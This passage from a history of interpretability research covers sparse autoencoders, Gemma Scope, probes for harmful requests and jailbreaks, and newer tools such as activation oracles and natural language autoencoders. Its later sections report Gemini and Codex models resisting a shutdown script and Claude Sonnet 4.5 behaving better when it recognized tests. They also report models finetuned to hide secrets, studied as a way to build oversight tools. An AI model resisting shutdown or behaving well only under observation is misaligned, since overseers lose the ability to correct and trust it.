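The last term adds $\lambda$ to the loss for each active feature, regardless of its strength. The penalty therefore doesn't cause training to underestimate the strength of active features, an error called shrinkage.

If a feature doesn't overlap with any other and its score is always accurate, dropping it at strength $a$ adds $a^2$ to the squared error and reduces the sparsity penalty by $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, dropping it lowers the total loss whenever $a$ is below $\sqrt{0.2}$, so the best threshold is about 0.45.

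Training can't find the threshold in the ordinary way. A tiny change in the threshold makes no difference on a given token unless the feature's score is right beside it, so the gradient is zero. But the average loss over all text does change smoothly, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate its slope from the few scores that fall in a narrow window around the threshold. They used a window width of 0.001, after rescaling the activations to a standard size. A narrower window makes the estimate noisier, while a wider one makes it more biased.

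The team compared JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs on Gemma 2 9B. At the same L0, JumpReLU reconstructed activations more accurately than Gated SAEs, the team's previous design, and at least as accurately as TopK. Human raters found features from all three about equally interpretable. Unlike TopK, JumpReLU can activate a different number of features on each token and doesn't need to compare features to choose which are active. However, a few JumpReLU features are active on more than 10% of tokens, and these tend to be harder to interpret. They made up fewer than 80 of the 131,072 features in one dictionary, or less than 0.06%.

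### Getting activations from disk to chip

Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and Gemma 2 9B has 42. The team recorded activations at three sites in each layer: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream after both. That makes 204 combinations of site and layer across the two models. The team trained each SAE on 4 to 16 billion tokens.

At most sites in the 9B model, an activation vector has 3,584 dimensions, and the team stored each number in four bytes. For 8 billion tokens at one site in one layer, that comes to

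$$8\times10^{9} \times 3{,}584 \times 4 \text{ bytes} \approx 1.15\times10^{14} \text{ bytes} \approx 104 \text{ TiB}$$

A tebibyte (TiB) is about 10% larger than a terabyte, and a pebibyte (PiB) is 1,024 TiB. Lieberum and colleagues put the total for all sites and layers of both models at about 17 PiB. Longer runs, some layers of Gemma 2 27B and spare tokens raised the amount they stored to about 20 PiB.

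Lieberum and colleagues saved the activations in files (shards) of 10 to 20 GiB and shuffled them in buckets of about a million vectors. A million vectors from the 9B model take up roughly 13 GiB, so one machine can shuffle a bucket in memory, which avoids the two passes over the whole dataset that a full shuffle needs. If the average document is 1,000 tokens long, a bucket mixes about a thousand documents, and a batch of 4,096 vectors contains around four from each. The team guessed that a perfect shuffle wouldn't improve the results much, but did not check this systematically.

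Reading the data back was harder than storing it. On eight of Google's TPU v3 chips, one training step for an SAE with 131,072 features took 45 milliseconds. Each step uses a batch of 4,096 vectors, so the disks have to supply

$$\frac{4{,}096 \times 3{,}584 \times 4 \text{ bytes}}{0.045 \text{ s}} = \frac{56 \text{ MiB}}{0.045 \text{ s}} \approx 1.2 \text{ GiB per second}$$

At that rate, a run on 8 billion tokens takes about a day. Training a language model on the same batch would only require reading the token IDs, which fit in 16 KiB.

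That figure is for one SAE, and the team wanted several at each site with different levels of sparsity. It released over 2,000 SAEs if these versions are counted separately, about five times the main count. Five jobs reading the data independently would need about 6 GiB per second.

The team solved this by putting servers between the disks and the training jobs. Each server reads one slice of the dataset and keeps a buffer of batches in memory. All the jobs for a site take batches from the same buffers, so one read from disk can serve all of them. The servers keep replacing the oldest batches with new ones. A job that crashes or falls behind may miss some batches, so each job records what it has seen, and the servers go through the data again for jobs that missed some. As a result, SAEs meant for comparison may see different data, or the same data in a different order. Lieberum and colleagues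 judged the extra speed well worth this loss of control.

### Splitting the data or splitting the model

With eight chips, a team can split either the batch or the SAE. If it splits the batch, every chip holds a full copy of the SAE and processes 512 of the 4,096 vectors. The chips then have to add up their gradients, which contain one number for every weight. If it splits the SAE by feature, as Anthropic did for Sonnet, the chips only have to add up their partial reconstructions.

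For an SAE with 131,072 features on the 9B model, the gradients take up about 3.5 GiB and the reconstructions 56 MiB. Splitting the SAE across chips therefore requires exchanging about 64 times less data than splitting the batch, and the team split the SAE for all but its smallest dictionaries. With 16,384 features, the computation is so quick that the chips spend most of their time waiting for data from the host computer. Splitting the batch reduces this wait because each chip loads only its own share. Lieberum and colleagues recommend splitting the batch just enough that loading takes slightly less time than computing.

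### Store or regenerate

The team stored 20 PiB of activations rather than running Gemma again each time it needed them. Lieberum and colleagues found that storing activations for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. They expected this to hold in general, although the exact ratio depends on the model and the infrastructure.

Storing activations should be even more worthwhile for larger models, because the compute needed to run a model grows faster than the size of its activations. Gemma 2 9B has about 3.5 times as many parameters as the 2B model but only about 2.5 times as many residual stream values per token.

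Regenerating activations makes more sense for a team that has limited disk space or slow disks, or that already knows exactly which SAEs it wants and can train them all during a single run of the model. Google DeepMind's researchers didn't know in advance exactly which SAEs they wanted. They wanted to try different sparsity levels and retrain whenever they liked, so storing activations mainly let them run experiments faster.

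In total, Gemma Scope used over 20% of the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Google DeepMind also puts this at about 15% of the computation used to train Gemma 2 9B, excluding that used by the larger model that helped to teach it. Templeton and colleagues thought that finding every feature in every layer of Sonnet would take more computation than training Sonnet, but Gemma Scope didn't attempt to find every feature. Most of its dictionaries have between 16,000 and 131,000 features, and only three layers of each of the two smaller models have dictionaries with a million.

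### What outsiders received

Replacing the residual stream with an SAE's reconstruction damaged the model's predictions more than replacing the output of one attention or MLP layer, even though the reconstructions left about the same share of the variance unexplained. Every later layer takes the residual stream as input, so small errors there do more harm. The SAEs did worst on a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings, probably because the team had trained them on mostly English text.

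Most of the SAEs were trained on the base models, which only continue text, but many researchers want to study the chat versions. For comparison, the team trained a few SAEs on the chat version of the 9B model. Inserting the base model's SAEs into the chat model harmed its predictions only slightly more than inserting the chat-trained ones did, which saved users some of the work of training new SAEs. The base SAEs compared less well on reconstruction error, perhaps because they lacked some chat-specific features that have little effect on the next token.

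### Gemma Scope 2

In December 2025, the team released a much larger set for Gemma 3, the next family of models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs and transcoders for every layer of all five model sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The storage and parameter totals in the table come from Google DeepMind's two announcements, the second of which is also titled *Gemma Scope 2* (2025).

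| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Every layer of | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B |
| Chat models | three layers of the 9B | every layer of all five |
| Models that span layers | none | four-layer crosscoders for all sizes; CLTs for 270M and 1B |
| Data stored | about 20 PiB (22.5 petabytes) | about 110 petabytes |
| Parameters trained | hundreds of billions | over 1 trillion |
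| Authors | 10 | 6 |

Gemma Scope 2 took about five times as much storage as Gemma Scope but has fewer authors. Callum McDougall, who had also been an author of Anthropic's Sonnet paper, led the writing and did most of the project. He could do so much because he adapted training code that Lieberum, Varma and Conmy had already written. The team kept nearly the same pipeline as in 2024 for SAEs on single layers.

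Gemma Scope 2 changed how the SAEs were trained. A new sparsity penalty pulled L0 towards a chosen target, so researchers could set the sparsity in advance, as they can with TopK. Another penalty eliminated features active on more than 10% of tokens. The team also used Matryoshka training, in which the first features in a dictionary have to reconstruct the activation on their own, then a larger group that includes them, and so on. This reduces feature absorption, where a general feature fails to activate in some cases because a narrower feature covers them.

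The multi-layer models needed new engineering. A version of Leo Gao's sparse kernels kept computation roughly proportional to the number of layers, but a CLT's parameters still grow with the square of that number. The team spread the decoder weights across many chips, a method McDougall and colleagues call "extreme model sharding", and split the batches as little as possible so that the chips rarely had to exchange full gradients. Even so, the team trained CLTs only for the two smallest models. For the others, it offers crosscoders covering four layers, at roughly 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth.

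To save training time, the team built these multi-layer models out of finished single-layer ones. Simply joining several SAEs together fills the new dictionary with duplicates, since a concept that persists through the model has a feature in each layer's SAE. McDougall and colleagues avoided this as follows:

1. Start with the earliest layer's SAE and take features from the front of its dictionary, where Matryoshka training puts the more general ones.
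2. For each feature taken, find the feature in each later SAE whose encoder best matches its decoder direction, and cross that one off.
3. Move to the next layer and choose from the features that remain.
4. Train the combined model, starting with a high L0 and lowering it to the target over 50,000 steps.

For example, if the method takes a "Denmark" feature from an early layer, it should skip the "Denmark" features in later layers and leave room for something else.

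After training, the features of one such crosscoder still pointed in directions fairly similar to their starting ones. McDougall and colleagues take this as a sign that single-layer features are good approximations to what a multi-layer model needs. The similarity could also mean that the starting point limits what training finds. Comparing this crosscoder with one trained from scratch would help distinguish the two explanations.

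The CLTs produced simpler attribution graphs than single-layer transcoders, as Anthropic had found. On a prompt where the model had to complete the acronym of a made-up "National Data Authority", fewer CLT features than transcoder features accounted for the same share of the influence on the output. Giving either type a direct linear path from the MLP's input to its output simplified the graphs further, because the features then only had to represent the part of the MLP's computation that a linear map could not.

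Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* acknowledged that the team no longer considered basic research on SAEs a priority. Nanda (2025) had explained the wider change in direction less than three weeks earlier, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. McDougall and colleagues were still interested in tracing large circuits and debugging strange behaviour, but less excited about inventing new kinds of SAE. They said they made a second release partly because of the quality of outside research that used the first.

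### Who used them

Researchers still use the first release two years later. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) tests a new training method on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and includes Gemma Scope SAEs in its comparisons.

Some research on Gemma 3 has benefited from having SAEs for every layer. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) examines whether automatic descriptions of features hold up across languages, scripts and rewordings. It uses an SAE at every layer of the 27B model and repeats the main analyses on two smaller models. Its researchers chose Gemma Scope 2 because they wanted to audit tools that people use, and the release saved them from having to train all those SAEs first. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) also builds on Gemma Scope 2, to study how further training changes a model's internals.

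The Gemma Scope dictionaries are popular, but some researchers who use them have questioned whether their features are the right ones. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), which used the Gemma 3 transcoders alongside others for Llama and Qwen models, argues that many transcoder features are essentially neurons. Releasing the dictionaries publicly made such criticism much easier, because outsiders could test the same features the lab had trained.

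The releases are also used for teaching. Google DeepMind said that ARENA, a training course for AI safety researchers, would replace its Gemma Scope exercises with ones based on Gemma Scope 2. Neuronpedia hosts demonstrations of both releases. Its *Gemma Scope* (2024) introduces interpretability to complete beginners, while its *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) concentrates on safety-relevant features in the 27B chat model. Programmers can load the dictionaries with SAELens, an open-source library, according to Google's download page for *gemma scope 2 4b it*.

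When SAEs for Gemma 4 appeared on Neuronpedia in May 2026, they came from Decode Research rather than from Google DeepMind.

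## Google DeepMind, 2025: testing sparse autoencoders against simpler methods and changing course

When Anthropic published its Sonnet paper in May 2024, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper checked it against a list of ten things it might achieve, which he had drawn up about two weeks earlier. By his count it achieved three. His main complaint was that Anthropic had not shown that SAEs could beat baselines, the simpler methods people already use for the same job. Anthropic had compared its features with simple steering directions, but only on seven hand-picked examples. Casper wanted an experiment in which researchers chose a list of changes to a model in advance, used an SAE to make them, and compared the results with those from finetuning and other established techniques.

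Some readers found this too harsh. One replied that it was important to know whether the method worked on a large model, and that outsiders could run Casper's comparisons but not Anthropic's scaling experiment. Another asked why steering didn't count as a practical task. Casper agreed that a fair comparison would be awkward, since an SAE takes a lot of computation before anyone can use it to change a model, but thought Anthropic still needed baselines. Ten months later, Google DeepMind's team, which had trained the hundreds of SAEs in Gemma Scope, published such a comparison.

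### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the results in March 2025. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with something as hard as catching a deceptive model, they should already be able to do something that simpler methods couldn't. Their test was to detect whether a user was asking for something harmful. Some of the prompts included a jailbreak, which is text meant to get a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Harmful requests were still labelled "harmful" when the jailbreak worked.

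The baseline was a linear probe, which gives each activation vector a score and flags the prompt if the score is high enough:

$$s = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} + c$$

Training sets $\mathbf{w}$ and $c$ from labelled examples. This probe is dense, meaning that it can use all 3,584 numbers in an activation vector from Gemma 2 9B. The SAE probes were sparse and could use only a small set $S$ of features:

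$$s = \sum_{i \in S} v_i\, f_i(\mathbf{x}) + c$$

One way the team chose the set was to take the features whose average activation differed most between harmful and harmless prompts.

The team thought sparse probes might outperform dense ones on unfamiliar prompts, though it didn't expect them to on prompts like those in the training data. A dense probe has thousands of weights, so it can fit accidental differences between the two groups of examples. A probe that relies on a few features for concepts such as danger and violence should be less likely to do this.

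The team used 4,046 examples for training and 1,014 for validation. Another 3,850 made up an out-of-distribution test, with prompts from different collections and two jailbreaks not in the training data. This test also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous instruction.

| Probe | Prompts like the training data | Unfamiliar prompts and jailbreaks |
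|---|---|---|
| Dense linear probe | nearly perfect | nearly perfect |
| One SAE feature | could not fit even the training examples | much worse than the dense probe |
| About 20 SAE features | nearly perfect | worse than the dense probe |

The team therefore didn't find the expected advantage in the setting it tested. The gap was generally small for probes with five or more features, but it persisted.

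Smith and colleagues worried that their comparison had been unfair to the SAEs, because Gemma Scope's SAEs for the chat model had been trained on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, with no real conversations. The team finetuned SAEs on chat data, but this closed only about half the gap to the dense probe. Training new SAEs from scratch on chat data gave similar results.

Part of the problem was information that the SAE had lost. If a linear probe reads the SAE's reconstruction instead of the real activation, its score is

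$$\mathbf{w} \cdot \hat{\mathbf{x}} + c = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{b} + c + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{d}_i)$$

This is a weighted sum over every feature, so the probe is no longer limited to 20. It still did worse on unfamiliar prompts than a probe on the real activations, which suggests that the SAE discards some of the model's information about harmful intent.

SAEs did help the team find flaws in its data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless prompts included questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions. The team removed this and other formatting differences. This made the comparison harder for the SAEs, because the dense probe might otherwise have learned to detect question marks and then failed on new data. Smith and colleagues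 thought they could plausibly have found the flaws without SAEs, given more time.

### A hundred more datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on 113 datasets. In one, the probe had to tell whether a headline had run on a newspaper's front page, and in another, whether one statement followed logically from another. The researchers also made the tasks harder by cutting the training data to as few as two examples, making one answer much more common than the other, flipping up to half of the labels, or using test data that differed from the training data.

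With so many SAEs and datasets, some SAE probe will beat the baseline somewhere by luck. To guard against this, Kantamneni and colleagues imagined someone who tries several methods, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and only then looks at the test data. They went through this procedure with five standard methods and then again with SAE probes added. The change in the test score is what SAEs are worth to that person. (The score was the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gets 0.5.)

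With plenty of clean data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. Adding SAE probes also didn't help on average when data was scarce or unbalanced. Validation data is unreliable for choosing a probe when labels are wrong or the test data differs from the training data, so in those cases the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with an ordinary linear probe. The SAE probe again had no advantage, and it often did worse when the test data differed.

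In one task, a single SAE feature scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English text. When the researchers translated the test prompts into French, its score dropped to 0.64 because the feature did not activate on the French phrase. An SAE feature can have a sensible label and still be narrower than the concept a researcher wants.

Anthropic had reported in October 2024 that SAE probes slightly beat ordinary ones on a biology-related task. Its method took each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, while most probes read only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets, SAE probes won on 19.6% of them, up from 2.2%. They then gave the baseline a better way to combine tokens, and the share fell to 8.7%. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the two lead researchers describe this as a recurring pattern, in which an apparent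 SAE advantage disappeared when they worked harder on the baseline.

An SAE feature led the researchers to suspect that a standard grammar dataset contained many wrong labels, and they used a vote by three language models to estimate the error rate at 25%. An ordinary probe flagged many of the same sentences, but the SAE was considerably easier to use because Neuronpedia already had descriptions of its features. The single SAE feature was also much more accurate than the probe on the mislabelled sentences.

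Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight kinds of SAE, from Anthropic's original design to OpenAI's TopK, Google DeepMind's JumpReLU and later variants. Newer designs were slightly better for probing, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant. Much of the engineering effort of 2024 had gone into lowering reconstruction error at a given L0, and the study found no clear evidence that this work made SAEs more useful for probing.

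The two studies overlap. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both, and both used Gemma Scope, though Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their core results with Llama Scope. By contrast, Tillman and Mossing at OpenAI got better results from SAE features than from raw activations on GPT-4o. But Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, had found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception, which supports Smith and colleagues.

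### Was it a fair test?

Training a linear probe requires labelled examples of a concept someone has already thought of. An SAE needs no labels, so it can find concepts nobody was looking for. Most critics of the probing results thought this was the purpose of SAEs and that the tests hadn't measured it.

In an online discussion of the results with Nanda, Anthropic researcher Sam Marks doubted that probing tests whether an SAE has found the right concepts, because even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalize better. A commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* gave possible reasons. Kantamneni and colleagues used the same layer of the model for every task, and other layers may represent some concepts better. A complicated concept may also consist of more simple concepts than a sparse probe can include. Smith and colleagues had reached a similar view, and wrote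 that they were a lot more confused about whether an ideal SAE should outperform simpler methods.

Another commenter suggested that the SAE might have found the model's own concept of harm, which could differ slightly from the one behind the labels. The feature would then describe the model accurately and still fail the test. One way to check would be to predict the model's behavior, such as whether it will refuse.

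Marks also thought that people were drawing too narrow a conclusion from strong baselines, which he believed should lower expectations for interpretability in general as well as for SAEs. He and his colleagues had used SAE features to stop a classifier that identifies people's professions from relying on gender, without any examples labelled by gender. It later emerged that deleting gendered words also worked well, so the task was easier than it had looked. Marks argued that when a simple method does as well as an SAE, the task often didn't need interpretability at all. He counted most linear probes among these simple methods, since their users want a classifier and never examine the direction it has learned.

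Nanda replied that people really want to detect harmful intent, so losing to a probe there still counts against SAEs. He would have been happy with a close second, but the size of the gap suggested to him that the SAEs had missed the concept. The objections do limit what the tests can establish, because the tests are good evidence about concepts that someone can name and label in advance, including much of what a company wants to monitor, but weak evidence about discovering new ones.

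### Why the team changed its priorities

Smith and colleagues called the probing results disheartening but not enough on their own to justify a change of direction. Other groups had also got poor results when they used SAEs to steer models or remove dangerous knowledge from them. The successes were mostly on narrow tasks, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions, which are text-search patterns that are probably easy for an SAE to represent. Weak feature activations also often seemed meaningless, and many features failed to activate on some examples of their concept. The team argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they beat the alternatives.

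The team therefore stopped treating basic research on SAEs as a priority. It also speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested" in them, because much of the investment had depended on the hope that SAEs would transform the rest of interpretability. Smith and colleagues gave no figures for how much effort was going into SAEs or how much would have been right.

The team recommended less work on the tradeoff between sparsity and reconstruction, and more on known flaws and on ways to train SAEs of acceptable quality with less compute. It didn't tell others to stop working on SAEs. In the first half of 2024, the months before JumpReLU and Gemma Scope, the team had a metric to improve but didn't know whether improving it helped. Nanda later said of this early SAE work that he hadn't learned much in that period.

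For its next projects, the team chose to compare models before and after a stage of training, study models that researchers had trained to deceive, and interpret models that reason at length before they answer.

### Pragmatic interpretability

In December 2025 the Google DeepMind team explained its new approach in two posts. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives up complete reverse engineering as the team's goal and proposes working directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI. The team expects partial understanding to be enough for many of these problems.

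The first recommendation is to measure progress with proxy tasks. The real goal usually concerns future models, which nobody can study yet, so researchers need a task on today's models that they think tracks progress toward it. To work toward uncovering hidden goals in future systems, for instance, one team can train a model to have a hidden goal and another can try to identify it. A proxy can mislead researchers as badly as reconstruction error did. A lie detector that only reacts when a model writes that it should lie would do well on a benchmark but miss real deception, so Google DeepMind advises researchers to keep looking for ways a method could succeed on the proxy without advancing the real goal.

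The second is to try simple methods first. The team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down while it was solving maths problems. Looking inside such a large model takes a lot of resources, so the researchers began by reading its written reasoning. Gemini seemed confused by two conflicting instructions. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model complied every time. Palisade Research, another AI safety group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with that instruction, so the explanation may not hold for every model.

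The third is to put a time limit on open-ended exploration. The team aims to explore for two weeks, then looks for an objective test of what it has found. If there isn't one, it usually moves on, and it advises others to extend a project only once. It accepts that some work, such as designing new kinds of model, needs longer.

A strict limit could rule out useful work, as one of the post's own examples shows. Researchers supervised by Jack Lindsey studied the "Assistant" character that chatbots adopt, and spent a month or two without a clear aim before they found a direction in the model's activations that they could test. The Google DeepMind team thinks the project might have failed if the researchers had started from proxy tasks. It thinks Lindsey's group can work this way because the group has very good judgment and is among the first to study each new Anthropic model.

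SAEs still have a place in this approach, mainly for suggesting hypotheses. While using them to study hallucination, researchers supervised by the team found features that are active when a model recognizes a person or thing it knows facts about. Steering with these features could make the model invent facts or claim not to know easy ones. Google DeepMind's companion post also describes a study in which Jiang and colleagues ran answers from xAI's Grok 4 through an open model, examined which SAE features became active, and found that Grok was unusually cautious. Because this method analyzes text, it didn't require access to Grok's internals.

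### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, who had worked on OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary, responded within a few days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, giving his own opinion rather than OpenAI's. He compared the pragmatic approach to fixing a program by printing a few values at a time, which can take many experiments and leave a misleading picture. He compared full understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. He also expects advanced AI to be very different from current models, and argues that someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to notice when it is about to fail.

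Gao disagreed that ambitious work lacks feedback. Researchers can replace a model's activations with what an explanation predicts and measure how much worse the model performs. He acknowledged that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind, so people use weaker ones, but he took this to mean that there is plenty of room to improve. He said that explaining a simple behaviour in 2022 took a circuit of more than two dozen whole attention heads, while half a dozen small parts can explain something about as complex in OpenAI's sparse models.

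A sceptical commenter replied that full understanding isn't achievable, because a large model contains more detail than any person could hold in mind. If Gao would settle for less, the commenter found his goal hard to distinguish from the pragmatic one. The commenter still liked most of the ambitious research and wanted it to continue. The disagreement is partly about how to describe the goal and partly about how many people should work on it.

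At a workshop that month, the academic researcher David Bau argued for research with no practical aim (*In Defense of Curiosity*, 2025). He said Galileo had no practical reason to point his telescope at the sky, but found the moons of Jupiter. A reader objected that Galileo had been thinking hard about whether the Earth moved and hoped to learn something about it. Bau agreed and added this to the text. The revised story supports curiosity about a big question, which is closer than the original to what Google DeepMind recommends.

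One critic of the December post doubted that researchers can plan for important discoveries. The critic argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and that a rule requiring work to pay off within ten years might have discouraged them. Google DeepMind concedes that undirected research may produce more of the biggest breakthroughs, and that its own team disagrees about how much of it to do. It responds that researchers enjoy such work and already do too much of it, though it admits that it can't easily tell whether this is true of ambitious reverse engineering. A later critique, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, argues that constant comparison with simple baselines determines which projects survive, and that these won't necessarily be the ones that increase understanding.

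The history of SAEs supports parts of both positions. Google DeepMind's team spent months improving scores on a measure that was not very informative, and a practical test would have shown this earlier. But OpenAI found its "toxic persona" feature in 2025 using a method that researchers had spent two years developing without this use in mind. A rule that stopped projects after two weeks without a practical result might have ended that work too.

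### New work from the same people

In January 2026, János Kramár, Joshua Engels and five colleagues published *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. By then, ten months after probes had beaten SAEs in the team's test, Google was using probes in deployed versions of Gemini. The interpretability team worked on the deployment with a separate group at Google, which added the probes to the products.

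The team has also kept publishing informal research updates. Two of them, listed among Engels's posts, concern supervised finetuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The team found that this stage produces many of Gemini's safety-relevant properties, and then studied filtering the examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, cites a workshop paper by Nanda and four others on activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about activations.

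The team may have been able to change course so easily because it was small. Eight people signed the March 2025 report, and seven of them had co-written Gemma Scope. The people who had built the SAEs also tested them and decided what to do next, so they didn't have to persuade a separate engineering group to give up its project. They could also move to new work. Kramár, who had written much of the code behind Gemma Scope, is the first author of the paper on probes. Six of the eight also worked on a 14-author paper that the team wrote with collaborators in June 2026.

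Other evidence suggests that team size wasn't decisive. OpenAI's SAE project had only four main builders, and one of them, Gao, became a leading defender of the ambitious approach. Lindsey's group had five people but belonged to a much larger team at Anthropic, and Google DeepMind presents the group as a model of pragmatic research. The change at Google DeepMind was also gradual, since the team released Gemma Scope 2, its largest set of SAEs, nine months after lowering their priority. Google DeepMind attributes the change to disappointing results and to more capable models that gave researchers better things to study, and adds that Google lets the team choose its own direction. It doesn't mention team size. Having the same people build and test the tools may have mattered more than team size, but three labs are too few to separate the two.

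## Anthropic, 2025 to 2026: from explaining whole networks to audits and monitors

While Google DeepMind's team was deprioritizing SAE research, Anthropic's larger team began using its tools in the company's pre-release safety audits of its models. Many tests in these audits put a model in an invented situation where it could do something harmful. A model that recognizes the situation as a test may behave better than it would in real use. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness.

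### Suppressing the signs of a test

Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, often wrote during misalignment tests that it seemed to be in a test. The interpretability team used SAEs to compare the model at earlier and later stages of training, and found that features for fake or suspicious content had grown stronger. The team then suppressed such representations, using SAE features and directions computed from contrasting prompts. Misaligned behaviour became more common in some tests, so part of Sonnet's good behaviour seems to have depended on recognizing that it was being tested. Nanda listed this work first among the case studies that had influenced his thinking on how to do interpretability.

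Suppression doesn't require a dictionary. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the directions that Anthropic used in its audit of a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. The auditors used the simple method that the team had compared with SAE features in 2024. They ran the model on two matched prompts, only one of which said it was being tested, and subtracted one set of activations from the other at every layer. Unlike an SAE, this method works only if the auditors already know which concept to look for. But someone still has to interpret an SAE's features, whereas Anthropic's two newer methods produce text.

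### Activation oracles

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) finetuned copies of language models to answer questions about the original models' activations. Each copy, called an activation oracle, takes one or more activation vectors and a question such as "What is the secret word?" and answers in ordinary language.

The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder token for each vector. After the oracle's second layer, the method adds the vector $\mathbf{v}$ to the oracle's own activation $\mathbf{h}$ at the placeholder, rescaled to the same length:

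$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \|\mathbf{h}\|\,\frac{\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{v}\|}$$

If $\mathbf{h}$ has length 20 and $\mathbf{v}$ has length 50, the method scales $\mathbf{v}$ down to length 20 before adding it. One oracle can therefore read vectors from different layers, or the difference between two models' activations, without separate calibration.

Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle on about a million examples of three kinds:

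- Questions about a chat in which the model had special instructions, for example to act like a pirate.
- Yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive.
- Requests to produce up to 20 tokens that came just before or just after the activations.

The third kind needs no labels, so researchers can make as many examples as they like. Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, took 10 hours of H100 time. Ameisen and colleagues had estimated thousands of hours for a large CLT on a model of about that size. An oracle can't trace a computation as a CLT does, but many more groups have enough compute to train one.

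The main tests used models that researchers had finetuned to hide something. In one, each of 20 models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another, a model secretly followed coded instructions. The oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method 52%, but prompting the model in the right way worked better than either. The oracles' training had included no activations from finetuned models, so they had generalized a fair amount.

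An oracle might do well just by recovering the text that produced the activations. To test for this, Karvonen and colleagues finetuned models on biographies of 100 invented people, gave the models only a person's name, and asked the oracle about that person's favourite food, sport and so on. The oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for an untrained copy, and the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 35%. The oracles can evidently read some knowledge that isn't in the prompt, though not much in the open models.

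Outside researchers had trouble using activation oracles. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the public Qwen3 oracles often gave answers too vague to be wrong, and confidently made up details when pressed. Many apparent successes could have come from decoding the nearby text and paraphrasing it. This is to be expected, because about 600,000 of the million training examples involve predicting nearby words, according to the forum post *Current activation oracles are hard to use*.

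A subtler problem is that an oracle may report its own inferences as the model's beliefs. *Activation Oracles*, Anthropic's summary of the research, gives the example of a model that represents several clues that a user is Irish, but not that conclusion. The oracle might combine the clues and report that the model believes the user is Irish. The summary still describes mechanistic understanding as Anthropic's "mainline approach" and presents oracles as a complement to it.

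### Natural language autoencoders

Unlike an oracle, which only answers questions, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without needing a question. It learns to do this without labelled answers. Kit Fraser-Taliente invented the method while in the Anthropic Fellows Program.

Like an SAE, an NLA compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the compressed version is a few paragraphs of text. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer $V$ takes an activation $\mathbf{x}$ and writes a description $z$, and the reconstructor $R$ turns the description back into an activation. Training minimizes the average of

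$$\|\mathbf{x} - R(z)\|^2, \qquad z \sim V(\mathbf{x})$$

The reconstructor can learn this by ordinary gradient descent, but the team trained the verbalizer by reinforcement learning because gradients can't pass through a choice of words. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training favours those that give the lowest reconstruction error. If three descriptions lead to errors of 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40, training makes the first more likely and the third less likely.

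This objective does not reward descriptions for being true or readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began by finetuning both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the end of a passage. A penalty then discouraged the verbalizer from drifting too far from this style. After finetuning, the reconstructions explained about 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raised this to 60 to 80%. The summaries may also have passed some of Opus 4.5's preconceptions on to the verbalizer, a possibility the team did not study carefully.

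### Do the descriptions mean anything?

A verbalizer and a reconstructor could in principle develop a private code that only looks like English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the verbalizer's descriptions, reordering their bullet points and translating them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the useful information is probably in the ordinary meaning of the text.

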